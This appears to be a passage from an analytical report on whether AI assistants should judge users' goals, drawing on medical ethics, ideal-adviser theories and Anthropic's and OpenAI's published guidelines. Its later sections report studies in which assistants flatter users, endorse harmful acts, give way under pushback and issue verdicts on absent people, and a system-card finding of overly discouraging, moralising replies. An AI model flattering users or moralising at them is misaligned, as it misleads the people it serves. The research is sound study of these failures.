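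Her case supports judging ends far better than Sam's does because, as far as anyone knows, nothing oppressive led him to want to be rich. An assistant that treated every surprising preference as adaptive would also be hard to correct, because it could dismiss a user's sincere disagreement as further evidence that the preference was adaptive.

### The doctor who argues with patients

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideals for how doctors might deal with patients' values, each of which an assistant could copy.

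| Model | How the doctor sees the patient's values | What the doctor does | What an assistant would do for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective and shared by both of them | Decides what is best and selects facts that encourage consent | Emphasise the losses so that he keeps his savings |
| Informative | Fixed and known to the patient | Gives the facts and carries out the patient's choice | Tell him the odds and help with the forms |
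| Interpretive | Unclear and often in conflict | Helps the patient work out what they want | Help him work out what wealth means to him |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the values that seem most worthwhile | Explain why it thinks he is undervaluing security |

"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" applies its models to a recently divorced 43-year-old woman who has gone back to work and has breast cancer that has not spread to her lymph nodes. At the time, doctors disagreed about whether chemotherapy would help patients like her. An informative doctor would give her the survival figures and describe the options. An interpretive doctor might suggest that she wants to fight the cancer but also needs time outside hospital, which favours radiation without chemotherapy. A deliberative doctor would recommend that she join a trial of chemotherapy, because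 she would receive excellent care and would help future patients, as earlier patients had helped her. In giving the second reason, the doctor asks her to value something she may not have considered.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, mainly because of how they understand autonomy. People have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. They govern themselves partly by asking whether what they want is worth wanting, and often need other people's help to do it. A doctor following the informative model gives no such help. Emanuel and Emanuel add that we already expect doctors to promote some values, as when they urge smokers to care more about their health, or urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex for other people's sake.

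The comparison with an assistant is imperfect. A deliberative doctor discusses only values related to health, which is what the patient came for help with. People bring an assistant every kind of question, so its role doesn't limit what it may criticise as clearly. The deliberative model also takes a lot of time. Emanuel and Emanuel accept that the informative model may be right in a walk-in centre, where the doctor sees a patient once and can't get to know their values. Sam's short conversation is much more like such a visit than a long relationship with a family doctor. An assistant that remembered months of conversations with him would have a better claim to argue about his ends.

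### Whose standard?

Emanuel and Emanuel admit that doctors have no special knowledge of how health compares with everything else people value. They partly answer this by saying that patients can choose a doctor whose attitudes suit them. Someone who wants to avoid surgery can look for a cardiologist who concentrates on diet and exercise. Anderson and colleagues' modes would give users a similar choice. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want companies to disclose what each mode is trained to achieve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to help set its standards, which would address some of the worries about whether a single company has the standing to judge users' ends.

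A short list of basic goods would be easier to agree on than a complete account of how to live. Most people could accept that health, friendship and freedom from another person's control matter, even if they ranked them differently. An assistant that relied only on such a list could question the woman's plan to give up all her friends. It would have much less basis for judging whether Sam should prefer wealth to a house. It might still object if losing the $40,000 would leave him unable to pay his rent, but it would have to ask him about his finances first.

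### How reliable is the assistant?

Even if some ends are mistaken, as Parfit thought and Street disputed, an assistant may not be able to tell which ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that strong language models had trouble reproducing human judgments on subtle moral questions. Models have improved greatly since then, but matching human judgments is a limited test when thoughtful people disagree and there is no agreed answer, as with how much Sam should care about money.

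A fairly accurate assistant could still be wrong most of the time when it objects. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users with coherent plans, 50 have mistaken ends. The assistant spots 40 of them, but it also wrongly objects to 95 (10%) of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 objections, about 30%, would be justified. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever mistaken ends are uncommon. This problem gives the assistant a reason to object only in clear or serious cases, and to express its objections as doubts rather than findings.

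Approval can also be unreliable. Telling Sam that wanting to be rich is a fine ambition judges his end as much as telling him that it is shallow. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that models endorse questionable ways of seeing a situation far more often than people do. If so, an assistant that began judging ends might mostly praise them, and users who already wanted approval would have little reason to doubt the praise.

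### Does voicing a judgment impose it?

In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome distinguishes what is best from what ought to happen. He imagines a valley where a river is about to flood one side or the other. Flood defences would leave all the farmers modestly comfortable. Without them, half the farmers will be ruined and the other half will become rich. Every farmer is optimistic that the river will flood the other side, so they all oppose the defences. Broome asks us to fill in the details so that building them is clearly better, but he is still inclined to think that the government shouldn't build them, because the farmers are unanimous.

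Broome's farmers disagree about probabilities rather than ends, but the distinction between respecting a choice and thinking it good also applies to Sam. The assistant can believe that investing would be worse for him but that the decision is his. It can then help him invest without pretending to agree.

Emanuel and Emanuel likewise separate persuading from imposing. They quote Plato's contrast between the doctor who gives orders to slaves and the doctor who treats free people. The second doctor explains the illness, learns from the patient and prescribes nothing until the patient is persuaded. On this view, the deliberative doctor isn't a paternalist, because patients can weigh the reasons and reject them.

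Giving reasons does not always have this effect. In the earlier experiment on moral dilemmas, ChatGPT's advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Some users may therefore adopt an assistant's view of their lives simply because it has one. Emanuel and Emanuel raise a similar danger as an objection to the interpretive model. A doctor may present their own values as the patient's, and patients who are overwhelmed by illness and unsure of their own views may accept them too easily. An openly stated opinion at least avoids that confusion. If the assistant says "I think you are giving up too much security for this", Sam can see that the opinion is the assistant's.

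The assistant can reduce the pressure further by first asking whether he wants its opinion, and by saying what would change its mind. It might tell him that it would keep the money, because losing five years of savings would limit what he could do next, but that it would think differently if he had other savings. He might then explain that his parents have offered him a home whatever happens, or that he has thought about starting again and doesn't mind. Either answer should affect the assistant's view.

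## The case for judging by what the user would endorse on reflection

An assistant could avoid choosing between what Sam says he wants and its own opinion by considering what Sam would want if he knew more and thought carefully. On this view, Sam can be wrong about his ends, but only by a standard he would accept himself.

Philosophers have developed the idea mainly as an account of what is good for a person. According to an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for you is whatever an improved version of you would want for you. That can depend on what the improvements are, since an adviser who has only learned more facts may agree with Sam, while one who also has better values may not.

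### Brandt, Railton and Smith

On the simplest desire-based account, whatever you want is good for you. That fails for someone who wants a strong drug and doesn't know its long-term effects. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by having the person repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it survived. Only information was supposed to change the person's desires, so nobody could use praise, threats or words like "shallow" to influence them.

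Suppose Sam wants to be rich because a cousin sold a start-up, and he has heard little about founders who failed. An assistant could describe how start-ups usually turn out and let Sam notice whether his enthusiasm lasts. Brandt thought a desire based on one untypical case may well disappear under this treatment. If Sam still wants to be rich after weeks of it, his desire has passed Brandt's test.

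Vivid information can also change desires without showing that anything was wrong with them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that dwelling on what people's insides are like might only make someone neurotic. Likewise, if Sam pictured bankruptcy every morning, he might come to fear all investments, including good ones.

In two 1986 papers, Peter Railton asked what the improved self would want the actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's version avoids a problem with copying the improved self's own desires. A fully informed Sam would never want financial advice, because he would have nothing to learn, but he might well want the actual Sam to get some.

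If full information is taken literally, though, the standard is useless for judging a gamble. A fully informed Sam would know whether the venture would pay off, and he would recommend investing only if it would. An assistant can't know that, so it has to imagine an adviser who is as uncertain as Sam about the outcome but understands better what it would be like to be rich or to start saving again from nothing.

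Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), used a similar figure to explain reasons for action. On his account, you have reason to do what your fully rational self would want you to do in your actual circumstances. That self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making your desires more unified, which can add desires as well as remove them. If Sam wants money, a different boss and fewer worries, he may realise that what he wants is independence, and then start to care about other things that would give him more of it.

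The adviser also has to allow for the actual person's weaknesses. Smith discussed a squash player who is furious after losing a match. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but this one would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his fully rational self would want him to leave. Likewise, a disciplined Sam might put $2,000 into the venture but tell the actual Sam to stay out, because the actual Sam wouldn't stop at $2,000.

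Smith also claimed that fully rational people would all want the same things for anyone in given circumstances. Many critics doubt this. If it were true, what Sam wants now would make no difference to what he would want in the end, and asking what he would endorse would be an indirect way of asking what anyone should endorse. That would weaken the main attraction of these theories. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind them as the idea that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to their own. Bernard Williams kept closer to this intuition by requiring a deliberative route that starts from what the person already cares about.

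### Could anyone compare all those lives?

An adviser comparing two lives has to know what each is like for the person living it. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable, and much of his case concerns how anyone could acquire that knowledge.

Descriptions don't seem to be enough, since nobody learns what it is like to raise a child by reading about it. The adviser could instead live each life in turn, but experiencing some lives requires not knowing about the others. A villager may be content partly because he has never seen a city, and someone who remembers ten years in a city can't experience that contentment. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that we should trust the judgment of someone who has just come out of so many bouts of amnesia.

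Even a successful adviser would have changed opinions along the way, and it isn't obvious why the last opinion should count for more than the earlier ones. Sobel also worries that an adviser with vastly greater understanding might see the actual person's ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that it wasn't worth continuing.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in a paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. She starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had absorbed every possible life would have a very different character from Sam's, and Sam could reasonably ask why he should care what this stranger wants for him. Rosati also argues that people need particular traits to appreciate particular ways of living, and no single personality can combine them all. A cautious person and a reckless one experience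 the same gamble differently, so an adviser would have to be both cautious and reckless to appreciate both experiences.

These objections are much stronger against a definition of a good life than against a method of giving advice. Sam's assistant can ask whether he has ever been without savings, and suggest that he talk to someone who lost theirs in a similar venture, without having to compare every life he could lead. Sam would then be better informed, even if nobody could ever be fully informed. But Rosati's worry still applies to large changes. If Sam became rich, he might come to care about money in a way that he would now find repellent, and more information would not settle which attitude should count.

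### Is there a rational Sam inside the actual one?

Economists reached a similar idea in a different way. The standard theory assumes that people's preferences stay the same across contexts, and it measures how well off people are by how far those preferences are satisfied. But experiments show that choices often change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which dish comes first on a cafeteria counter. Many behavioural economists treat these changes as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, a method called preference purification.

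In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that trying to find what a person really wanted by removing the errors from their choices relies on a hidden assumption about the mind. It assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

But there may be nothing of the kind to reveal. A customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front need not hold a false belief or make an error in logic. The cake looks more tempting when it is closer. A customer with perfect reasoning and complete knowledge of nutrition might feel the same pull, and logic doesn't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health.

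Sam could be in this position too, since his choice may depend on which considerations the assistant mentions. Giving him both sides would be better than giving him one, but his reaction might then depend on which side he heard last. In that case Sam has no settled preference for the assistant to discover, and "what you would want on reflection" partly describes the effect of the conversation.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned this critique, including its claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence of what they are. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarified their description of the approach and accepted that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind preference purification without relying on an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, treating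 purified preferences as a standard for assessing a person's attitudes that nobody has to find in the person's mind.

That is a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but it makes the standard less definite. On the wide-scope reading, structural rationality alone doesn't determine whether Sam would endorse giving up the house or the gamble.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and finds that the main approaches use different principles to infer from people's behaviour which preferences should count. Some assume that these preferences don't vary with context. Others rely on consumer sovereignty, the idea that people are the authorities on their own good. These principles can conflict in a case like Sam's. If he says he was right to feel bold on Friday and cautious on Monday, an adviser who insists on one stable preference has to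 overrule him. If the adviser defers to him instead, there is no stable preference to use as a standard.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules both appeal to reflection, though neither relies on it alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It is dated January 21, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses the clauses on reflection in the revised Model Spec, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026.

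| Issue | Anthropic's constitution for Claude | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Users have a right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Claude can voice concerns but should respect their wishes | The model supports the user's thinking and doesn't substitute its own judgment |
| Reflection | People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection | The model considers how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer |
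| Guessing at real wants | Claude shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is ambiguous | The model's prediction of what a user would eventually decide isn't a decision by the user |
| The user's good | Claude gives weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | The model can point out that a harder choice may serve the user's "deeper commitments" |
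| Outside standards | Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life | Firm safety boundaries, and social norms by default |

The documents nearly agree on who decides. Both would let an assistant tell Sam that he may regret losing his savings, but not secretly obstruct him. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the same principle as helping human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

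Anthropic and OpenAI use reflection differently, however. In Anthropic's constitution, the phrase "would endorse on reflection" applies to reliance on Claude. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve. OpenAI applies reflection to choices in general, such as sending an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise that possibility when appropriate, but it should leave the user to do the reflecting. OpenAI says the same approach should govern how its models treat instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

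The constitution goes further towards judging ends. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about a person's flourishing, and they don't define flourishing as whatever the person would endorse. They say people often see flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of care. This standard for judging one person's influence on another is based on human experience rather than on a particular user's values. It would give Claude a reason to ask about isolation when talking to the woman who plans to give up her job and friends, even if she showed no sign of wanting to reconsider.

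OpenAI's "deeper commitments" sound closer to the user's own values, but somebody has to decide which commitments are deeper. Sam saved for a house for years, which suggests he cared about it a great deal. He might answer that he always wanted to be rich and saved only because he was afraid. An assistant that calls the house his deeper commitment has chosen between these two explanations of his saving.

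Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to have this problem. Waiting until morning would do little harm, the recipient would be better off without the insults, and the sender would probably be grateful. An adviser who checked only coherence, one who judged ends, and one who considered what the sender would endorse on reflection would all recommend waiting. Sam's case is more useful because the three would disagree once he has heard the risks and accepted them.

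Otherwise Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and mostly approves of it. He contrasts its rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. Rules should make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a model has done what the company wanted, but a rule to raise considerations "when appropriate" leaves the model to make most of the difficult judgments. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model can take a side when a user asks it to, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

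Askell and colleagues also leave open how much latitude to give users, which matters for Sam. They call this difficult to decide and are especially concerned with things a user can do with almost no effort, such as supplying possibly false context or invoking autonomy. They discuss someone who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. Sam's statement that he no longer wants a house is just as easy to make, although he has much less reason to lie about it.

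Companies can at least collect evidence on whether people endorse their own reliance on assistants. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions. They analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants had donated from their histories, then showed the participants the results. The participants had often been unaware of how much they used models this way, and they said they were dissatisfied with it.

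So how much people rely on an assistant is poor evidence that they would endorse relying on it. But the study is small, and people who donate their chat histories to researchers may be unusually interested in their own habits. The word "oracle" could also have made participants more critical of their behaviour than "adviser" would have. As with the cafeteria counter, what people endorse on reflection may depend on how someone presents the facts to them.

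### Which Sam should the assistant follow?

Even an assistant that could predict Sam's reflective judgment would have to decide which of his values to start from. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser drops anchor if it stubbornly preserves the values a user began with, and chases the horizon if it adjusts to whatever the user aspires to now. When Sam's goal changes from a house to wealth, an adviser that drops anchor keeps advising him as someone who wants a house, while one that chases the horizon switches to wealth as soon as he does.

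Lang's adviser would have far more information than Sam's two messages provide. It would build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they wish to become, using interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of their behaviour. It would then look for advice that narrows the gap between the two. In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous homestay host. A useful answer would depend on what the user believes about meat and hospitality and what sort of person they hope to be.

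But people's pictures of who they want to be are often vague, romanticised or contradictory, and they change. Some changes are revisions of what the person values. Others are cases of akrasia (acting against your own better judgment), as when someone gives up on a demanding goal because today is hard. An adviser that accepts every change will help people talk themselves out of their commitments, and one that resists every change will hold them to commitments they have outgrown.

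Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser has more authority than a flatterer but doesn't decide for the user. The adviser points out discrepancies between what people say they value, what they aspire to and what they do, and sometimes asks whether they are re-evaluating a goal or giving in. It could point out to Sam that he has spent years saving for a house and dropped the idea within one message. It could also ask when he first had doubts about the house, and whether he would still want to invest if the venture took no new money until next month.

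Lang also thinks that an adviser shouldn't blindly accept a radical change of course without a radical justification, such as an experience that transforms what someone values. This protects people from impulses and other people's influence, but it favours old values over new ones. If Sam wanted a house only because his parents expected it, he had no radical justification for that goal either. It seems fairer to ask for his reasons for both the old goal and the new one, and to be more cautious about changes he can't undo. An hour of excitement is a good enough reason to view a different flat, but a poor one for spending five years of savings.

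It's also possible that neither the house-loving Sam's disapproval nor the new Sam's enthusiasm settles the matter. Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, not by how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. On this view, an adviser should ask how Sam would feel about being rich if he were rich, and about having no savings if he had none, treating the second outcome as nine times as likely.

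Judging by what the user would endorse on reflection gives the assistant a clear question to ask, but adaptive preferences are a problem for this standard. If Sam lost everything and was content with much less within two years, the loss would look less serious by this standard than most people think it is.

### Better-informed coherence or a judgment about ends?

Reflection could mean learning the facts, imagining the options vividly and sorting out conflicts. An assistant that uses this standard never has to say what is worth wanting. The standard is stricter than the coherence test, which Sam passed with one sentence, because he would have to keep his new end after thinking about what he would be giving up. Still, some people would endorse terrible ends even after reflection, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula would endorse torture.

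Reflection could also include seeing what is good and bad about an end. Caligula's aim of causing suffering for its own sake would then fail the test, because nobody who properly appreciated how bad suffering is would want that. But the test would then include a view about which ends are worth having, and "what you would endorse" would mean something close to "what you ought to endorse".

An adviser can check which standard it is using by imagining that Sam reflects for a month, understands everything and still wants to invest. If the adviser would then have no objection, it was testing whether his choice would be coherent if he were better informed. If it would conclude that Sam can't have reflected properly, it was judging his end and attributing that judgment to him.

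David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why anyone should prefer an improved person's reactions to an actual person's. We trust a watch that works properly because it tracks the time better, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If better-informed people are similarly better at tracking what is worthwhile, then some things are worthwhile independently of their reactions, and the substantive account of reasons is right. Most ideal-adviser theorists can't give this answer. According to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a blog post about Sobel's work, they take the improved person's response to constitute the normative fact rather than to track it. They therefore need another explanation of why information should improve the response.

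Sobel later offered an explanation of why Sam should care about facts, without assuming that wealth has a value independent of Sam. When people want something, they want it as it really is, not as they mistakenly imagine it. Someone who wants to be a doctor because they picture grateful patients, and not the paperwork, would accept that learning about the paperwork matters. The explanation works less well for the further improvements some theorists want, such as greater unity among desires, because Sam may not care how unified his desires are.

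An assistant is more useful when it helps users reflect than when it tells them what they would conclude on reflection. It can give Sam information, ask him to imagine both outcomes and suggest that he wait, and he can then say what he thinks. Lang doubts that even a "Socratic" adviser could do this without values of its own, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises.

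Telling Sam in advance what he would conclude on reflection is riskier. He can reject "I think you care too much about money" as the assistant's opinion, but "On reflection, you wouldn't want this" is a claim about his own mind, and an assistant that has read two messages has very little evidence for it. If he disagrees, the assistant can always reply that he hasn't reflected enough. OpenAI's clause about predictions is a good safeguard because an assistant that follows it has to treat "no, I would still want this" as an answer.

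The standard is more useful for people whose judgment is temporarily impaired. If the man who wants to stop treatment for a curable illness is depressed, an assistant can ask whether he would want his healthier self to have a say. But if he would still want to stop after reflection, an assistant that objects needs a reason that doesn't depend on what he would endorse.

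## What assistants do when users defend a poor choice

When Sam said he no longer wanted a house, his assistant could have kept objecting, given in, or replied that the choice was now consistent with his values. Researchers have measured how often real assistants give in, which they usually call sycophancy. Most of their material is about partners and quarrels rather than savings, and the results depend heavily on what each team chose to count.

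### Giving way under pushback

Anthropic's guidance study comes closest to Sam's situation. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check the study's roughly 38,000 conversations for sycophancy. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

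Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but relationships produced the most cases. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those, which is about a third of all the sycophancy in the sample. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

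Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pushback has this effect because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and because Claude has only the user's account.

These figures don't show that pushback doubles the chance of Claude giving way. The classifier checks, among other things, whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if a user challenges it. Users who push back may also bring harder problems. The two rates don't separate users who merely insisted from users who, like Sam, added something new. Even with pushback, Claude avoided sycophancy in about four out of five conversations.

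*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each making a claim they had labelled in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify, and varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. They counted a reply as "inappropriate agreement" if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Across 14 models, the average rate was 34% when the user was defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 14% when the user invited criticism. This suggests that models are less likely to challenge users who seem closed to disagreement. However, each conversation contained only one user message, so the study doesn't measure whether models give way under pressure.

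### Training Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used its findings to train its next models. It identified the kinds of pushback that tended to draw sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic conversations about relationships around them. For each conversation, Claude produced two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded them on how well they followed the company's constitution, which describes good conduct as Anthropic sees it, rather than on whether a user would have liked them.

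To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written Claude's side, a technique called prefilling. This makes the test hard because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. It is like taking over from an assistant that had already told Sam the venture was a smart way to get rich, and having to decide whether to take that back.

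Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. It also improved on personal guidance in general, although the new scenarios were all about relationships. Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, improved too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

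Anthropic doesn't claim that the synthetic conversations caused the fall. Many other things change between generations of Claude, and Anthropic had no otherwise identical Opus 4.7 trained without those conversations for comparison. The test cases may also favour the new models, because Anthropic picked conversations in which older models had failed. A new model that failed just as often overall, but in different conversations, would look better on that set. Claude models did the grading in both training and the analysis, although Anthropic's staff checked a small subset by hand. The evidence that Opus 4.7 holds its position better is still fairly good, but the halved rate isn't an estimate of how often it gives way in everyday use.

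A model can also overcorrect. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a report on the model's tests) recorded much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that lectured Sam about greed would be making that mistake.

### How models compare with human advisers

A rate of 9% or 18% is hard to judge without knowing how often people give way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often eleven models and humans endorsed something the user had done or was planning to do. It examined only replies to a single message, not what happened after pushback.

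| Material | Number of items | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the crowd had faulted | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | No human answers | 47% |

The paper's best-known result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", probably refers to a difference of 49 percentage points. On general advice, humans affirmed users' actions 39% of the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying counts in a preprint with the same title. By those counts, the eleven models affirmed users' actions 77% to 94% of the time. The models' average of 87% is 48 percentage points above the human rate, or 2.2 times as high. An increase of 49% over the human rate would give only about 58%. The Decoder also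 reads the published chart in percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above people. The 49 is probably the average of the differences for the three kinds of material (48, 51 and 47 points).

But these rates leave out most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies into explicit endorsement, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement and neutral, and calculated the main rates from only the two explicit categories. On general advice, this excluded 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and about two-thirds of the human ones.

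Across all replies, however, people explicitly endorsed the user's action in 12% of their answers, and the models did so in between 11% and 40% of theirs. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were no more approving than people. The models differed from people more consistently in how rarely they disapproved. People explicitly disapproved in 19% of their answers, and no model did so in more than about 7%. For someone in Sam's position, the lack of objections may matter more than the extra approval.

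The human answers used as the standard came from newspaper-style advice columnists and top-rated Reddit comments, and both may be blunter than a friend would be. No one decided whether each action in the general questions deserved support, so some of the models' endorsements were surely right.

The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate is zero. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases when they had to give only a verdict, and endorsed the writer's conduct in 56% when they could answer freely. One writer had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

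A model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of these writers, so the 51% could partly reflect poor judgment rather than flattery. The result is still bad for anyone who wants to know whether they owe someone an apology.

The harmful statements included plans to lie about sending documents and to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Qwen endorsed 22%, Claude 29%, GPT-5 57% and DeepSeek 71%. But GPT-5 took an explicit side in only 8% of its replies, so its rate is based on about 500 answers out of more than 6,400.

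Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and the Claude model they used was Sonnet 3.7. The results are good evidence that models from several companies tended to side with the user, but they don't show how current models behave.

### Verdicts on absent people and ready-made messages

Assistants can also take over too much of the decision. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade how far users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, then to summarise groups of similar conversations without revealing individual chats.

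About 7,900 conversations showed moderate or severe signs that users were handing moral judgments to Claude. They asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and Claude often answered with a verdict on someone who wasn't there, which users rarely disputed. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame by percentages and told people "you must leave". In the worst groups, it did this over dozens of exchanges without helping users work out what they wanted from a relationship.

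In about 13,200 conversations, users showed moderate or severe signs of handing over decisions or actions to Claude. Claude wrote ready-to-send messages for flirting, breaking up and confronting relatives, sometimes specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Many users answered "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next instruction. Some later regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in these conversations.

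Such conversations were uncommon overall, and severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But when Sharma and colleagues combined moderate and severe cases, and included those where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% for software development. These figures are for conversations that could disempower someone, whether or not they did.

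Firm verdicts and sycophancy often go together. If a user describes a quarrel and Claude declares the other person abusive, Claude has made a moral judgment and may also have told the user what they wanted to hear. Anthropic's guidance study gives a similar reply, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, as an example of sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* reports that models tested on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If the partner had described the quarrel instead, they might therefore have received an equally confident verdict against the user.

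In these conversations, Claude was sometimes far too willing to judge, but it mostly judged other people's characters and what the user should do next, rather than the user's ends. The conversations are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if an assistant told Sam, once and openly, that he cared too much about money. They are better evidence that an assistant can be confident about a situation that only one person has described to it.

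Users tended to like these exchanges. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share of thumbs up was well below average when the transcript showed that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, probably because many of them had said they regretted it. It stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

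A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The ratings still give companies reason to be cautious about treating approval as a sign of good advice.

### Where the agreement comes from

Preferences like these are a common explanation for sycophancy. If people choose the more agreeable of two replies, training on their choices will make the assistant more agreeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Mrinank Sharma, found that people tended to prefer replies that matched their beliefs.

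Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that this explanation is only partly right. They took three public datasets in which people chose between two replies, and graded how far each reply agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from paid workers, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

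Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, where agreeing does no harm. The worrying cases are mistaken claims about morality or other people. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. So human feedback doesn't have to reward a user's unfair grievance, and whether it does may depend largely on whom a company asks and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so they don't know how much sycophancy each would produce.

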